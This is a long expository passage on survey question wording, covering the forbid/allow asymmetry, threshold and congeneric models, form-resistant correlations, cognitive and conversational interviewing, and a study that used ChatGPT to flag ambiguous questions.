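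Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, reached a similar conclusion in Britain. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on an issue that did not exist, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to. The researchers argue that people look for the question's likely meaning and then answer in light of their party loyalties and current political debates, rather than choosing at random. If people build their answers from the question's wording in this way, changing a verb could easily change the answer.

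Zaller and Feldman (1992) extend this idea to ordinary political questions. They argue that most people have no single fixed attitude to report. When asked a question, people recall a sample of their ideas about the topic and answer from that sample. They are more likely to recall ideas that the questionnaire or recent events have made prominent.

A small push from the wording could matter more for people with mixed considerations. Suppose a person thinks of three considerations and sides with the majority of them. If each has a 60 percent chance of being against the speeches, the person will oppose them 65 percent of the time. If "forbid" brings civil liberties to mind, as Rugg suggested, and lowers that chance to 50 percent, opposition falls 15 points to 50 percent. For someone whose considerations are 95 percent against the speeches, the same 10-point drop lowers opposition only from 99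 to 94 percent.

On this view, wording should most affect people with *mixed* thoughts, who may still care a great deal about the issue. This might help explain why the intensity and importance of an opinion did not predict wording effects in Krosnick and Schuman's experiments. The certainty question is a better test because it asked whether people found the issue difficult to decide, and there the two gaps were nearly the same. This is only weak evidence against Zaller and Feldman's view as an explanation of Rugg's gap, because the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of 10 points.

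### Sensible answers and misleading percentages

Hippler and Schwarz's explanation falls between a difference in meaning and a response artifact. In their account, respondents understand both verbs, and both halves of the sample have the same opinions about the speeches. The answers differ because a "no" can express opposition to a proposal or just a lack of support for it. An indifferent person can therefore correctly answer no to both questions.

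Reading "no" as opposition is a mistake. A newspaper could report Rugg's result as "75 percent against free speech for democracy's enemies", but on Hippler and Schwarz's account, 21 of those 75 people were not against it. Answers from the half asked about forbidding are just as easy to misread, because 46 percent would not forbid the speeches but only 25 percent wanted to allow them. A "yes" is safer to interpret, because only people with a definite view give one.

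A pollster who accepts this account can publish the "yes" answers from both halves and treat the remainder as uncommitted. But the remainder may include people who mildly oppose the speeches but not strongly enough to say yes to "forbid". Such people could explain the whole gap instead. Offering a middle answer, such as "it doesn't matter to me either way", would let the indifferent identify themselves. The marijuana experiment suggests that many would choose it, although some people with mild opinions probably would too.

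## Do both wordings measure the same attitude?

Hippler and Schwarz attribute the gap to indifferent people who say no to both questions. But people with mild opinions could also say no to both. Suppose opinions of speeches against democracy lie on one scale, from wanting the speakers jailed to wanting the police to protect them. Each wording has its own *response threshold*, the point on the scale beyond which a respondent says "yes". People far enough towards the jail end say yes to "forbid", and people far enough towards the protection end say yes to "allow". If the thresholds are at different points, the people between them say no to both.

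### One scale with two thresholds

Suppose that opinions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that higher numbers mean a more favourable view of the speeches. In Rugg's experiment, 25 percent said yes to "allow", so that threshold has to cut off the top quarter of the distribution. The 54 percent who said yes to "forbid" have to lie below the other threshold. If Φ(z) is the share of the distribution below z, then

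Share saying yes to "allow" = 1 − Φ(0.67) = 0.25

Share saying yes to "forbid" = Φ(0.10) = 0.54

The thresholds are 0.57 standard deviations apart, and the 21 percent of people between them produce Rugg's gap.

The model's perfect fit is not evidence for it, because two adjustable thresholds can match any two percentages. Hippler and Schwarz's account, in which 21 percent of people are indifferent, fits equally well. A distribution of another shape would also fit, with different thresholds. Zero on this scale is the average opinion in 1941, not a neutral one, so we can't tell from the model whether the people between the thresholds lean towards the speeches, against them or neither way.

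Comparing experiments is slightly more informative. If the thresholds depend only on the verbs, the distance between them should stay the same as opinion changes.

| Question | No to "allow" | Yes to "forbid" | Distance between thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, published 1941 | 75% | 54% | 0.57 |
| Same, 1983, people very certain of their view | 31.3% | 14.3% | 0.58 |
| Same, 1983, people who found it difficult to decide | 43.1% | 24.5% | 0.52 |
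| Interracial marriage, 1989 | 32% | 19% | 0.41 |
| Speech by an admitted communist, 1989 | 35% | 34% | 0.03 |

For Rugg's question, the distance between the thresholds hardly changed in four decades, although opposition to the speeches fell a great deal. But that distance almost disappears for the communist's speech, so the thresholds must also depend on the topic. If each topic can have its own thresholds, the model can fit any result.

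The threshold account has one advantage over indifference. It can explain why the very certain people in Krosnick and Schuman's 1983 experiment showed a gap, because people who are very certain of a moderate opinion can still fall between the thresholds. Holleman and colleagues also mention a study by Holleman that compared the asymmetry with several measures of attitude strength across a set of questions and found no relation.

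The two verbs might also bring up different attitudes, with "forbid" measuring how people feel about censorship and "allow" how they feel about enemies of democracy. Researchers cannot rule this out from the marginals (the overall percentages) alone, so they have to look at who says yes to each question.

### Correlations without the noise

*Congeneric questions* measure the same underlying quantity, though their scales and reliabilities may differ. If T is a person's attitude, and A and F are their answers to an "allow" and a "forbid" question, scored so that higher always means more favourable, the questions are congeneric if

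A = a₁ + b₁T + e₁

F = a₂ + b₂T + e₂

The constants a₁ and a₂ raise or lower everyone's answers, b₁ and b₂ are positive and set the scale, and e₁ and e₂ are random errors. A wording effect can come from a difference between a₁ and a₂ while T stays the same. If everyone's answers to one question shift by the same amount, the percentages change but correlations don't.

Random error does reduce it, however. Del Giudice (2024) defines reliability as the proportion of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores, and credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct for unreliability:

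Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of A × reliability of F)

Two questions can measure the same attitude even if their answers correlate at only 0.72. If their reliabilities are 0.64 and 0.81, the highest correlation we can expect between them is the square root of the product, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the correlation corrected for measurement error is 1.0.

Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, tested whether "forbid" and "allow" questions measure the same attitude in two experiments, one on environmental issues and a replication on ethnic groups. After correcting for measurement error, she found that "forbid" questions correlated with "allow" questions as strongly as either kind did with identical questions. If the verbs had brought up different attitudes, the mixed pairs should have correlated less. She concluded that the questions are congeneric,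 meaning they measure the same underlying attitude, and that people express similar attitudes differently on the answer scales.

This is better evidence for the threshold account than any comparison of percentages, but the method has three weaknesses. First, the same people must answer both wordings, and any who try to be consistent will make the questions look more alike than they are.

Second, a correlation is hard to measure precisely. With 200 people and an observed correlation of 0.72, the 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected correlation in the example above would run from about 0.90 to 1.08, even if we knew the reliabilities exactly. A true value of 0.90 would mean the questions share only 81 percent of their variance after correction.

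Third, yes-or-no answers need special treatment, because a difference in thresholds can by itself lower the correlation between two questions. If Rugg's respondents had answered without any error, only the 21 percent between the thresholds would have said no to both questions, which is a favourable answer to one and an unfavourable answer to the other. The ordinary correlation would then have been 0.63, and a researcher who overlooked the thresholds would wrongly conclude that there were two attitudes. Finer answer scales reduce the problem, and some statistics allow for thresholds directly.

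### What "yes" and "no" stand for

If the attitude is the same, the two questions must differ in how people turn it into an answer. In 2006, Holleman reported ten experiments on the meanings of "yes" and "no". She found that the verbs' extreme connotations, which make people with moderate opinions reluctant to answer yes to either question, explain only part of the asymmetry. Answers to "allow" questions also have less well-defined meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, which makes "allow" questions a less homogeneous measure of the attitude.

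The threshold model can include this by letting people have different thresholds for "allow". That variation alone cannot explain Rugg's result. If everyone's threshold for "forbid" were at 0.10 and their thresholds for "allow" were normally distributed around the same point, between 50 and 54 percent would say no to "allow", however widely the thresholds were spread. For 75 percent to say no, many people would need a higher threshold for "allow".

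The word "allow" could have this effect if some people take it to mean "not forbid" and put their threshold at 0.10, while others take it to mean official approval and set a higher threshold. The second group must then include at least 46 percent of respondents, because a smaller group could not raise the share of "no" answers from 54 to 75 percent even if everyone in it said no. The question would be ambiguous in that case, but the answers could still depend on a single attitude.

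Variation in thresholds would also weaken the relation between "allow" answers and other measures. This is consistent with Holleman's 1999 result, because congeneric questions can differ in reliability. The less reliable question can still be useful. When Kamoen and colleagues compared ratings of texts in 2013, they found that positive, negative and two-ended questions could all give reliable answers.

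### Timing the answers

Correlations give only indirect evidence about how people answer, so researchers have also tried to time the process. They treat the first three steps of answering (understanding, recall and judgment) as one stage, and fitting the judgment to the available answers as a second. If wording affects the first stage, at least one of the questions brings up an attitude the researcher did not mean to measure. If it affects only the second, the two questions can be equally valid, but a "no" to one doesn't mean the same as a "yes" to the other.

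Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, timed answers to a questionnaire about medical and ethical issues. The questions asked either whether the government should allow something or whether it should be forbidden. Respondents pressed a button when they had read the question, and only then saw the possible answers. Reading took about as long with either verb, but choosing an answer took longer with "forbid".

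They also built a mathematical model of how people represent attitudes in memory and turn them into answers. They estimated its parameters from the "allow" answers and used the "forbid" answers to test several versions. The version they chose predicted both the answers and the distribution of response times. In that version, the asymmetry comes from a higher response threshold for "forbid", and its size depends on both the respondent and the issue.

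A much simpler model shows how a higher threshold can change both answers and response times. Suppose that reasons to forbid something come to mind at random, on average one per second, and that people say yes once they have enough reasons, or no if three seconds pass first. Raising the threshold from two reasons to three lowers the share who say yes from 80 percent to 58 percent, and those who say yes take longer on average.

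Chessa and Holleman's model was fitted to one set of answers and could predict another, which is impressive. But the test was not fully independent, because they used the "forbid" answers to choose between versions of the model. It is also unclear which threshold is out of place. Their model raises the "forbid" threshold, whereas Holleman's ten experiments suggest that the "allow" answers are less well defined. Rugg's percentages depend on the distance between the thresholds, so they are consistent with either one being out of place.

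In *Agree or Disagree?*, Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2011) raise another problem, which is that Chessa and Holleman's respondents could not look back and forth between a question and its answers the way people normally do. Kamoen and colleagues therefore recorded eye movements while people read survey questions normally.

The study had 56 participants, nearly all university students, and tracked the eye movements of half of them. All participants answered 90 questions about smoking policy. Sixty of these had a positive and a negative version, such as one asking whether higher cigarette taxes were a good idea and another asking whether they were a bad idea. The researchers varied the answer scales throughout, so participants couldn't know how they would have to answer until they looked at the options. The first reading of the question should therefore involve only the first stage.

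The analysis covered four groups of questions. In the table, "favourable" means in favour of the policy or practice, whichever word the question used. The averages are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Topic | Favourable answers, positive → negative wording | Question reread, positive → negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| New smoking rules | 78% → 82% | 39% → 52% |
| Other measures against smoking | 61% → 73% | 41% → 66% |
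| The role of politics | average 3.69 → 3.89 | 51% → 53% |
| Protecting vulnerable people from smoke | average 2.91 → 2.88 | 44% → 54% |

People took about as long to read the questions the first time with either wording, and about as long each time they reread them. But in three of the four groups, people went back to negative questions significantly more often. Kamoen and colleagues conclude that people form the same judgment either way, but more often have trouble matching it to the answer options when the wording is negative.

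The results for the last two groups of questions count against this explanation. Wording changed people's answers about the role of politics but not how often they reread the questions, while for questions about protecting people from smoke, it changed the rereading but not the answers. If trouble with the answers causes the wording effect, changes in rereading and changes in answers should occur together. Kamoen and colleagues suggest that some questions about politics were so general that people reread them whatever the wording. This is possible, but they thought of it after seeing the data.

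With 28 people, the study could also have missed real differences in reading time. For the role of politics, participants who later reread a question had spent 17 percent longer on their first reading when the wording was negative (2,276 versus 1,939 milliseconds), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Rereading may not belong to the second stage either, since people may go back because they have started to reconsider their opinion. Kamoen and colleagues reply that negative words would then cause rereading mainly when questions are difficult or readers are weak. They found that which questions people reread varied mostly from person to person. But they estimated this variation as p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases with rereading. Any yes-or-no outcome has this variance, even a coin toss, so the figure is no evidence about the cause.

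A second eye-tracking study, *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?* (Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues, 2017), did find a difference in the first stage, where words such as "bad" took slightly longer to read than words such as "good". Later differences were much larger. People reread negative questions longer and more often, especially when they answered no. The researchers think that this "no" has a softened meaning. A reader who answers no to "This book is bad" may mean only that it isn't bad, not that it is good. Readers need effort to work out this meaning, but it also makes "no" an easy answer to accept.

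This explanation is not specific to "forbid", so it could apply to the many other word pairs that show an effect. It also differs from the simple model above, in which a higher threshold mainly delays people who say *yes*. However, people chose their own answers, so those who said *no* to negative questions may have been slow for some other reason, such as mixed feelings about the topic.

People read negative words slightly more slowly, but this does little to undermine the idea that both wordings measure the same attitude. A word can take longer to read without changing what people think about smoking. But the slower reading does mean that the 2011 study's failure to find a difference in the first stage was weak evidence that there was none.

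### Relations that survive a change of wording

A researcher who only wants to know whether educated people are more tolerant might not care which verb the questionnaire uses. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, tested whether such conclusions depend on wording. A *form-resistant correlation* is a relation between answers and another variable that stays the same when the wording changes, even if the marginals change. Kalton and Schuman point out that analysts who compare groups instead of reporting marginals assume their correlations are form-resistant.

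Congeneric questions come close to satisfying it. If random error in the answers is unrelated to education, then

Correlation of answers with education = √reliability × correlation of attitude with education

If the attitude has a correlation of 0.50 with education, a question with a reliability of 0.64 will show a correlation of 0.40, and one with a reliability of 0.81 will show 0.45. The two correlations must have the same sign, and their ratio must be the same for income, age or any other variable.

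Differences in percentages are less stable. Suppose that everyone has the thresholds from Rugg's experiment but that groups differ in their average opinion:

| Group's average opinion | No to "allow" | Yes to "forbid" |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Rugg's respondents | 75% | 54% |
| One standard deviation more favourable | 37% | 18% |
| Two standard deviations more favourable | 9% | 3% |

The first two groups differ by 38 points on one question and 36 on the other, so an analyst would reach the same conclusion with either verb. But the last two differ by 28 points on "allow" and only about 15 on "forbid". Someone who saw only the percentages might think the wording affected the groups differently, even though the thresholds are the same for everyone.

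In Schuman and Presser's national samples, the relationships between education and people's answers mostly held when the researchers offered a middle answer or changed how fully the question stated both sides. Offering a "no opinion" option had a limited effect on these relationships. But conclusions about education could change when the researchers replaced a choice between two statements with "agree or disagree", let people answer in their own words instead of picking from a list, or changed the tone of a word. Replacing "allow" with "forbid" changes the tone, so analysts who use either verb cannot assume that their correlations would hold with the other.

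A question that asks people to agree or disagree can create a false link between education and opinion. Suppose half of the people at every level of education blame crime on individuals more than on social conditions, but 20 percent of the less educated agree with any statement. If the statement blames individuals, 60 percent of the less educated will agree, compared with 50 percent of the others. If it blames social conditions, 60 percent of the less educated will still agree, so only 40 percent will seem to blame individuals. Education then appears to make people less inclined to blame individuals under the first wording and more inclined to under the second, although it has no relation to what they believe.

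Combining several questions into one score does not necessarily help, and Schuman and Presser found it inadequate. Averaging reduces random errors that differ between questions, but if all the statements blame individuals, the tendency to agree will affect them all in the same direction.

In one example from Kalton and Schuman's review, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement when respondents picked what they most wanted in a job from a list, but these differences disappeared when respondents answered in their own words. The review also describes experiments with questions that first asked whether people had an opinion. Asking this first hardly changed how opinions related to background variables such as education, but it sometimes changed how opinions related to each other, making the relation stronger in one case and weaker in another.

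Two methods can also produce similar overall results but different correlations. Alwin and Krosnick's 1985 paper, *The measurement of values in surveys*, used the 1980 General Social Survey to compare two ways of measuring what people value: asking them to rank a list of qualities, and asking them to rate each quality separately. The paper found that both methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but gave different results about the underlying values that link people's answers.

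Rankings and ratings can give different correlations because ranking one quality higher pushes another down. With five qualities whose ranks vary equally across people, the average correlation between them has to be −0.25, whatever people think. Ratings have no such restriction, and someone who rates everything as very important pushes the correlations up.

Krosnick and Alwin returned to the discrepancy in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (1988), using data from 466 adults in the same survey. Their strict version of the hypothesis covers relations among values as well as relations between values and other variables. Later research has used a weaker version, in which ranking and rating should agree once the analyst allows for the peculiarities of each method. *Similarities Between Ranking and Rating Measures of Values Preferences* reports that comparisons have given mixed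 results even under the weaker version. That study, of work values in the Netherlands, found two similar groups of people with both methods and suggests that other groups appear with only one. A correlation can therefore hold across question forms for some respondents and not for others.

### Should pollsters stop reporting percentages?

Moore (2012), in *What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)*, recounts a public disagreement in 1988 over how far these relations can be trusted. In 1987, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott had argued in *Science* that no question or set of questions can measure preferences in an absolute sense. They wanted researchers to rely instead on changes over time and differences between social groups.

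Eleanor Singer replied that this did little to defend surveys, and warned that retreating to trends was a short way from "being blown out of the water altogether". She argued that even if researchers kept the wording and everything else about a survey constant, which she thought unlikely, a trend would still depend on one way of measuring opinion. If critics can dismiss the percentages because another wording would have given different ones, they can also ask what a change in those percentages means.

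Schuman answered that hundreds of experiments had shown relationships between variables to be much more robust than marginals, as the survey pioneer Samuel Stouffer had pointed out decades earlier. He concluded that relationships were safer to report for practical purposes, and he wanted less emphasis on isolated percentages.

The threshold model helps show where each of them is right. If the thresholds stay put while opinion shifts, both wordings will show a trend in the same direction, which supports Schuman. But the size of the trend may differ between wordings, as it does for the groups in the table above. And if a word becomes less harsh over the years, its threshold moves, and the percentages change even though opinion hasn't. Asking both questions every time would reveal this if only one threshold moved, but not if both moved together.

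Opposition to the speeches fell between 1941 and 1983 under both wordings of Rugg's question. On the General Social Survey, however, the gap in support for spending on crime between the wordings "halting the rising crime rate" and "law enforcement" shrank between 1994 and 2004, so the trends from the two wordings would have differed by 7 points. Schuman was right that relationships are usually safer, but Singer objected that they are not always safer. Schuman himself, in his 1982 review with Kalton, had warned against relying uncritically on form-resistant correlations.

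Moore objects that Schuman's advice is of little use to pollsters whose clients want to know what the public thinks now. He compares two polls about new bicycle lanes in New York. One included an argument for each side and found 59 percent in favour and 35 percent against. The other used neutral wording, offered a no-opinion option, and found 23 percent in favour, 21 percent against and 56 percent without an opinion. Among people who gave an opinion, support still differed, at 63 percent in the first poll and 52 percent in the second. Moore thinks experts should be able to say which result is more realistic.

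In his reply, *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, Schuman (2012) takes a more moderate position than his critics had attributed to him. If he had no better evidence, he would pay attention to a single question about bicycle lanes, but he would rather have two versions because each gives different information about public attitudes. He rejects treating the percentages as an unofficial referendum.

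Schuman describes dealing with this problem when a medical society wanted a survey on the use of animals from pounds in research. He agreed on the condition that an opponent help write the questions. The two sides settled most of their disputes over wording, and for the two that remained, he ran split ballots with each side's preferred version. The wording made little difference in one case but had a clear effect in the other, and the two sides had to decide how to interpret and report that effect.

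### One attitude can have two meanings

Holleman's correlations make it likely that the same people tend to be on the permissive side with either verb, but it doesn't follow that "forbid" and "not allow" mean the same thing.

Suppose a survey asks whether a city should limit cars to 50 kilometres an hour, and whether it should limit them to 30. Both answers depend on how much a person wants slower traffic, so the questions could be perfectly congeneric, with a lower threshold for the first and a higher one for the second. But they mean different things, and a person can consistently say yes to one and no to the other. "Forbid" and "not allow" also mean different things if people picture arrests for one and a refused permit for the other. The corrected correlation will still be 1 if hostility to the speakers determines both answers.

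The method also can't detect misreadings that occur at random, though it can detect those that the same people make every time. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, and a double negative makes 20 percent of people give the opposite of the answer they intend, with different people making the mistake each time. Their answers will correlate at 0.6 with an error-free measure of the same attitude, and the question's reliability will be 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.6/√0.36 = 1, because the correction removes the misreadings along with all other random error. If the *same* people misread the question every time, its reliability will be 1, and the corrected correlation will stay at 0.6.

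A negative result would be more informative. Congeneric questions cannot have relations of opposite sign with a third variable unless their errors are also related to that variable. In Smith's 1984 data, "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" had opposite relations to views about taxes, which is good evidence that the two phrases do not measure the same attitude. The welfare pair would be a useful check on a study like Holleman's, because the corrected correlation between the two wordings should be below 1.

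A shared attitude therefore justifies some uses of a question but not others. Researchers can use either "forbid" or "allow" to find out who is more tolerant of the speeches, as long as random error and the tendency to say no are equally common across groups. But they can't use the share of people who would not forbid the speeches to estimate the share who would allow them. To learn whether people thought of arrests, permits or nothing in particular, researchers have to ask them how they understood the question.

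## How do survey researchers find out what a question was taken to mean?

Since the early days of surveys, researchers have asked people how they understood questions, mostly while testing draft questionnaires. They have also explained a question's terms to see whether the answers change.

### Everyday words that people misread

In the 1960s, the British researchers Belson and Speak checked how people understood questions about television. Kalton and Schuman report that almost all respondents misinterpreted two of these questions. One was "What proportion of your evening viewing time do you spend watching news programmes?" Very few people knew what "proportion" meant, and only 1 of 246 knew how to work one out. The other was about whether people usually watched the advertisements between programmes on a weekday evening. Many took "weekday" to mean any day of the week, or any day except Sunday.

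Hess and Singer's *The Role of Respondent Debriefing Questions in Questionnaire Development* describes the method Belson developed. Specially trained interviewers visited people the day after they completed a questionnaire and questioned them intensively about seven of their answers. The interviewers used memory aids, detailed follow-up questions and cross-checks to uncover misunderstandings.

This method can detect misreadings that respondents don't notice themselves, but it can also make a question look worse than it is. Someone who leaves the room whenever advertisements come on will correctly say no, whatever they think a weekday is. Someone who can't calculate a proportion may still say "about a quarter" and be roughly right. The share of people who misread a question can therefore be higher than the share who answer it wrongly. People may also forget within a day what they were thinking,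 and work out a plausible interpretation for the interviewer instead.

### Thinking aloud and follow-up questions

Belson's interviews were an early form of *cognitive interviewing*, which is now a standard way to test draft questions. People say what they are thinking as they answer, or the interviewer asks follow-up questions called *probes*, such as what a term means to them or why they chose their answer. Interviewers can use probes to examine any of the four steps of answering.

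Cognitive interviews are better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. Hess and Singer note that researchers usually interview only a few deliberately chosen people, and that there are no well-established rules for analysing the results. If 10 percent of the population misreads a question, ten randomly chosen people will all read it correctly about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). Thinking aloud may also make people consider a question more carefully than they would in an ordinary survey.

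Hess and Singer recommend putting some probes into a larger trial of the questionnaire, as they did in 1994 for an American survey on hunger. One question asked whether people had ever eaten the same thing for several days in a row because they had only a few kinds of food and no money for more. When asked to put the question into their own words, almost half of 294 people did not mention money. The question was meant to identify people living on cheap foods such as rice and beans, but 37 percent of those who had said yes included meat among the foods they ate.

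The missing references to money are fairly weak evidence, because people shorten a long question when they repeat it and may leave out what seems obvious. The foods are stronger evidence because they show what people were reporting when they said yes. The researchers rewrote the question to ask about "low-cost foods" and gave examples.

### Probing a random few

Howard Schuman proposed a cheaper method in 1966, the *random probe*. Interviewers ask each respondent to explain a few randomly chosen answers, so every question gets some explanations without making the interview much longer. In his original study, each respondent explained 10 of their 200 answers.

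Smith (1988), in *Random Probes of GSS Questions*, applied the method to 25 attitude questions from the 1984 General Social Survey, with about 55 to 65 people explaining their answer to each. The interviewers mostly used neutral probes such as "I see, why do you say that?" Smith and an assistant then tried to infer each person's answer from the explanation. They were right 87 percent of the time overall, but only 55 percent when people explained why they had called themselves liberal, moderate or conservative.

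A wrong guess did not always mean someone had misunderstood the question. One person who was afraid to walk alone at night and another who was not both explained that the street was very quiet. Some people who had said they were "pretty happy" talked about a divorce or a job they disliked, apparently to explain why they weren't "very happy".

A correct guess also doesn't prove that the person understood the question. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for elderly parents to live with their grown children, and a few people thought the question was about adult children living off their parents. Such a person could disapprove and give reasons that clearly matched their answer, even though they had misunderstood the question. Smith therefore also looked for unintended readings directly. When asked whether men who refused to register for the draft should be "punished in any way", two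 people said no but then suggested penalties, such as denying the men student loans.

Smith found that fewer than 10 percent of people misread any of these questions, and concluded that respondents mostly understood them as the researchers did. This is far more reassuring than the British results, but the methods differ in what they can detect. A person asked why they watch advertisements on weekdays will probably talk about advertisements, and the interviewer won't learn that they were counting Saturday. Small samples can also miss rarer problems. If none of 60 people shows signs of misreading a question, the true rate of misreading could still be about 5 percent.

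Researchers now use probes in online surveys too, a method called *web probing*. It reaches many more people than cognitive interviews, and no interviewer can influence the explanations, but nobody is there to ask what a vague reply means. *Asking Probing Questions in Web Surveys* (Behr, 2012) compared three versions of a probe and found that people gave more meaningful explanations when the screen showed them the original question and their answer. Respondents also became less likely to reply with each additional probe, so explanations collected late in a survey may come mainly from the most patient people.

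*Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* (Hadler, 2025) distinguishes probes that come directly after a question from those that come later or at the end of the survey. Late probes don't interrupt the questionnaire, but people have more time to forget what they were thinking when they answered.

If an interviewer followed Rugg's question with a neutral probe, people would probably give reasons for their answers, such as the value of free speech. To find out what people thought "forbid" meant, the interviewer would have to ask something more specific, such as what would happen to a person who made the speech anyway. But that question might make people think of arrest. Asking it after both the "forbid" and "allow" versions would help, because the probe alone could not cause a difference between the two halves of the sample.

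### Interviewers who may explain the question

In a 1997 experiment, Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad let some interviewers explain what the questions meant and measured how much this improved the answers. Schober, Conrad and Fricker describe the design and add three more groups in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (2004).

Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau telephoned people in a government laboratory and asked 12 questions from official surveys about work, housing and purchases. The respondents answered for fictional characters, using documents such as floor plans, job descriptions and receipts. The official surveys define their terms in detail, so the researchers knew each correct answer. The interviewers had studied the definitions but could not see the documents, so they could not steer people to the right answer.

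Half of each person's cases were simple and half were complicated. For example, one question asked whether someone had bought household furniture. The receipt was for an end table in the simple case and a floor lamp in the complicated one, and the official definition of furniture excludes floor lamps. Another question asked whether Pat had more than one job. Pat babysat for one family in the simple case and for several in the complicated one, but both officially count as one job.

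All interviewers began by reading the question as written. Those in one group then had to let respondents interpret the question themselves, and could only repeat it or use neutral phrases such as "whatever it means to you". Those in the other group could explain the terms in their own words, on request or whenever they thought the respondent needed help.

In simple cases, almost every answer was correct whether interviewers kept to the script or could explain the question. In complicated cases, Conrad and Schober report in *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys*, 28 percent of answers were correct when interviewers kept to the script and 87 percent when they could explain. The original summary, in Conrad's *Conversational Interviewing*, gives the improvement as "almost 60%", which means percentage points, since the share of correct answers roughly tripled.

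The researchers deliberately chose cases in which a definition would matter, so the 28 percent doesn't estimate how often people answer official surveys correctly. It also doesn't mean that people were bad at English. Many English speakers would call a floor lamp furniture, and they need to be told that the survey's definition excludes it.

The three groups added later had interviewers with intermediate amounts of freedom:

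| What interviewers could do | Correct in complicated cases | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the script | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| Explain in their own words, if asked | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition, if asked | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Read out the definition, asked or not | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| Explain in their own words, asked or not | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

Unrequested help mattered because people often didn't realise they needed it. When they could ask for an explanation, they did so in only 47 percent of complicated cases. Conrad and Schober found the same problem in an online version, where people could click on a term to see its definition. People clicked in 83 percent of complicated cases if the instructions told them to use definitions to make sure they understood, but in only 23 percent if the instructions only said that definitions were available.

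The explanations seem to have improved answers through their content, not simply by making conversations longer and people think harder. In 46 complicated cases, interviewers read or explained only parts of a definition that had nothing to do with the problem. People then answered correctly 33 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when they had no explanation at all. This evidence is limited because the cases were few and not chosen at random.

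### The same test in people's homes

Complicated cases might be rare in real life. Conrad and Schober tested this in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (2000). They asked 227 Americans ten questions about their own homes and purchases, then repeated the questions about a week later. Interviewers followed the script in every first interview. In the second, they could explain the questions to 109 randomly chosen people, while the other 118 had another scripted interview.

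People who had two scripted interviews changed 11 percent of their answers. This is the *noise floor*, or how much answers vary when people are asked the same wording again. People whose second interviewer could explain the questions changed 22 percent. For example, one person first said that five people lived in their home, then said four a week later, after the interviewer explained that people living away at school didn't count.

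Any new way of interviewing might lead people to change their answers, so more changes don't necessarily mean better understanding. Conrad and Schober therefore also asked people who reported a purchase to list what they had bought. In the first interviews, 57 percent of these purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second interviews, the figure was still 57 percent when interviewers followed a script, but 95 percent when they could explain the questions. This is good evidence that explanations changed how people understood the questions, although the interviewers had also told people in advance that official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask for help.

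An interviewer who explains a question can talk someone into an answer. Schober and colleagues recorded a conversation about whether anyone in a household had a business. The respondent said that Harry did gardening on the side. The interviewer asked whether Harry had a listing in the telephone book, then suggested that the gardening wasn't technically a business, and the respondent agreed. In the field study, interviewers gave accurate definitions for 95 percent of the questions they explained, but only five interviewers were allowed to explain questions.

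### Explanation as a test for ambiguity

These experiments suggest a way to test whether a question is ambiguous. Researchers randomly split a sample in half and ask both halves the same question, but give only one half a definition. For example, telling people that lamps don't count as furniture should change the answers only of those who would otherwise have counted them. If the definition changes the answers by more than chance would explain, some people must have been reading the question differently, so it was ambiguous.

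That conclusion holds only if the definition is reasonable. If a survey defined "furniture" to include cars, many people would report their cars, but that would not mean "furniture" is ambiguous in ordinary use. Probes can help because they show which readings people arrive at without guidance. Researchers can then use a definition to test whether choosing between those readings changes the answers.

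The definition must also clarify the meaning without influencing answers in any other way. Explaining "assistance to the poor" as "help for children who would otherwise go hungry" might raise support by arousing sympathy, even among people who already understood the phrase that way. Similarly, a definition of the speeches Rugg asked about could make them sound more dangerous.

A question may be ambiguous even if defining its terms makes no difference to the answers. Someone who bought a lamp needs to know whether "furniture" includes lamps, but someone who bought a table can answer without a definition, so a test that used only tables would miss the ambiguity. People can also ignore a definition. Kalton and Schuman describe a check on the 1966 census in England and Wales which found that one in six householders had reported the wrong number of rooms. The researchers who ran the check thought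 this was mainly because people already had their own idea of what a room was and ignored the official definition.

Researchers could apply the test to "forbid" and "allow" by telling everyone that making one of the speeches will be a crime if the government forbids them or does not allow them. If the gap disappeared, people had probably been picturing different policies. If the gap remained and follow-up questions showed that people had accepted the definition, the cause would more likely be how they judged the policy or chose between yes and no.

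### Asking a language model to find other readings

Researchers can only define the terms that they realise are unclear. Metheney and Yehle (2025), in *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, tested whether ChatGPT could help find them. They gave it 262 questions from three established surveys and asked it to list up to five features of each that could make people interpret the question differently. One of the questions was "Do you own a car?", which Smith used in 1988 to show how many problems a simple question can have. Someone might say no because they lease a car or own a truck, or yes because they own a wreck that hasn't run for years.

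The researchers gave every question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three versions of the prompt for each. One version described the question's writer as a survey expert, another as a linguist, and the third gave no description. They started a new chat each time and sorted the replies into 11 types of problem, such as a vague term, an unclear time period or two questions in one.

On average, the models raised 2.7 types of problem per question. GPT-4 raised about half a type more than GPT-3.5, and in particular was more likely to label a question leading or sensitive. But 98 percent of the replies flagged a vague term, so that warning does little to help a researcher choose which questions to rewrite. The rate was so high partly because the researchers had defined this category too broadly.

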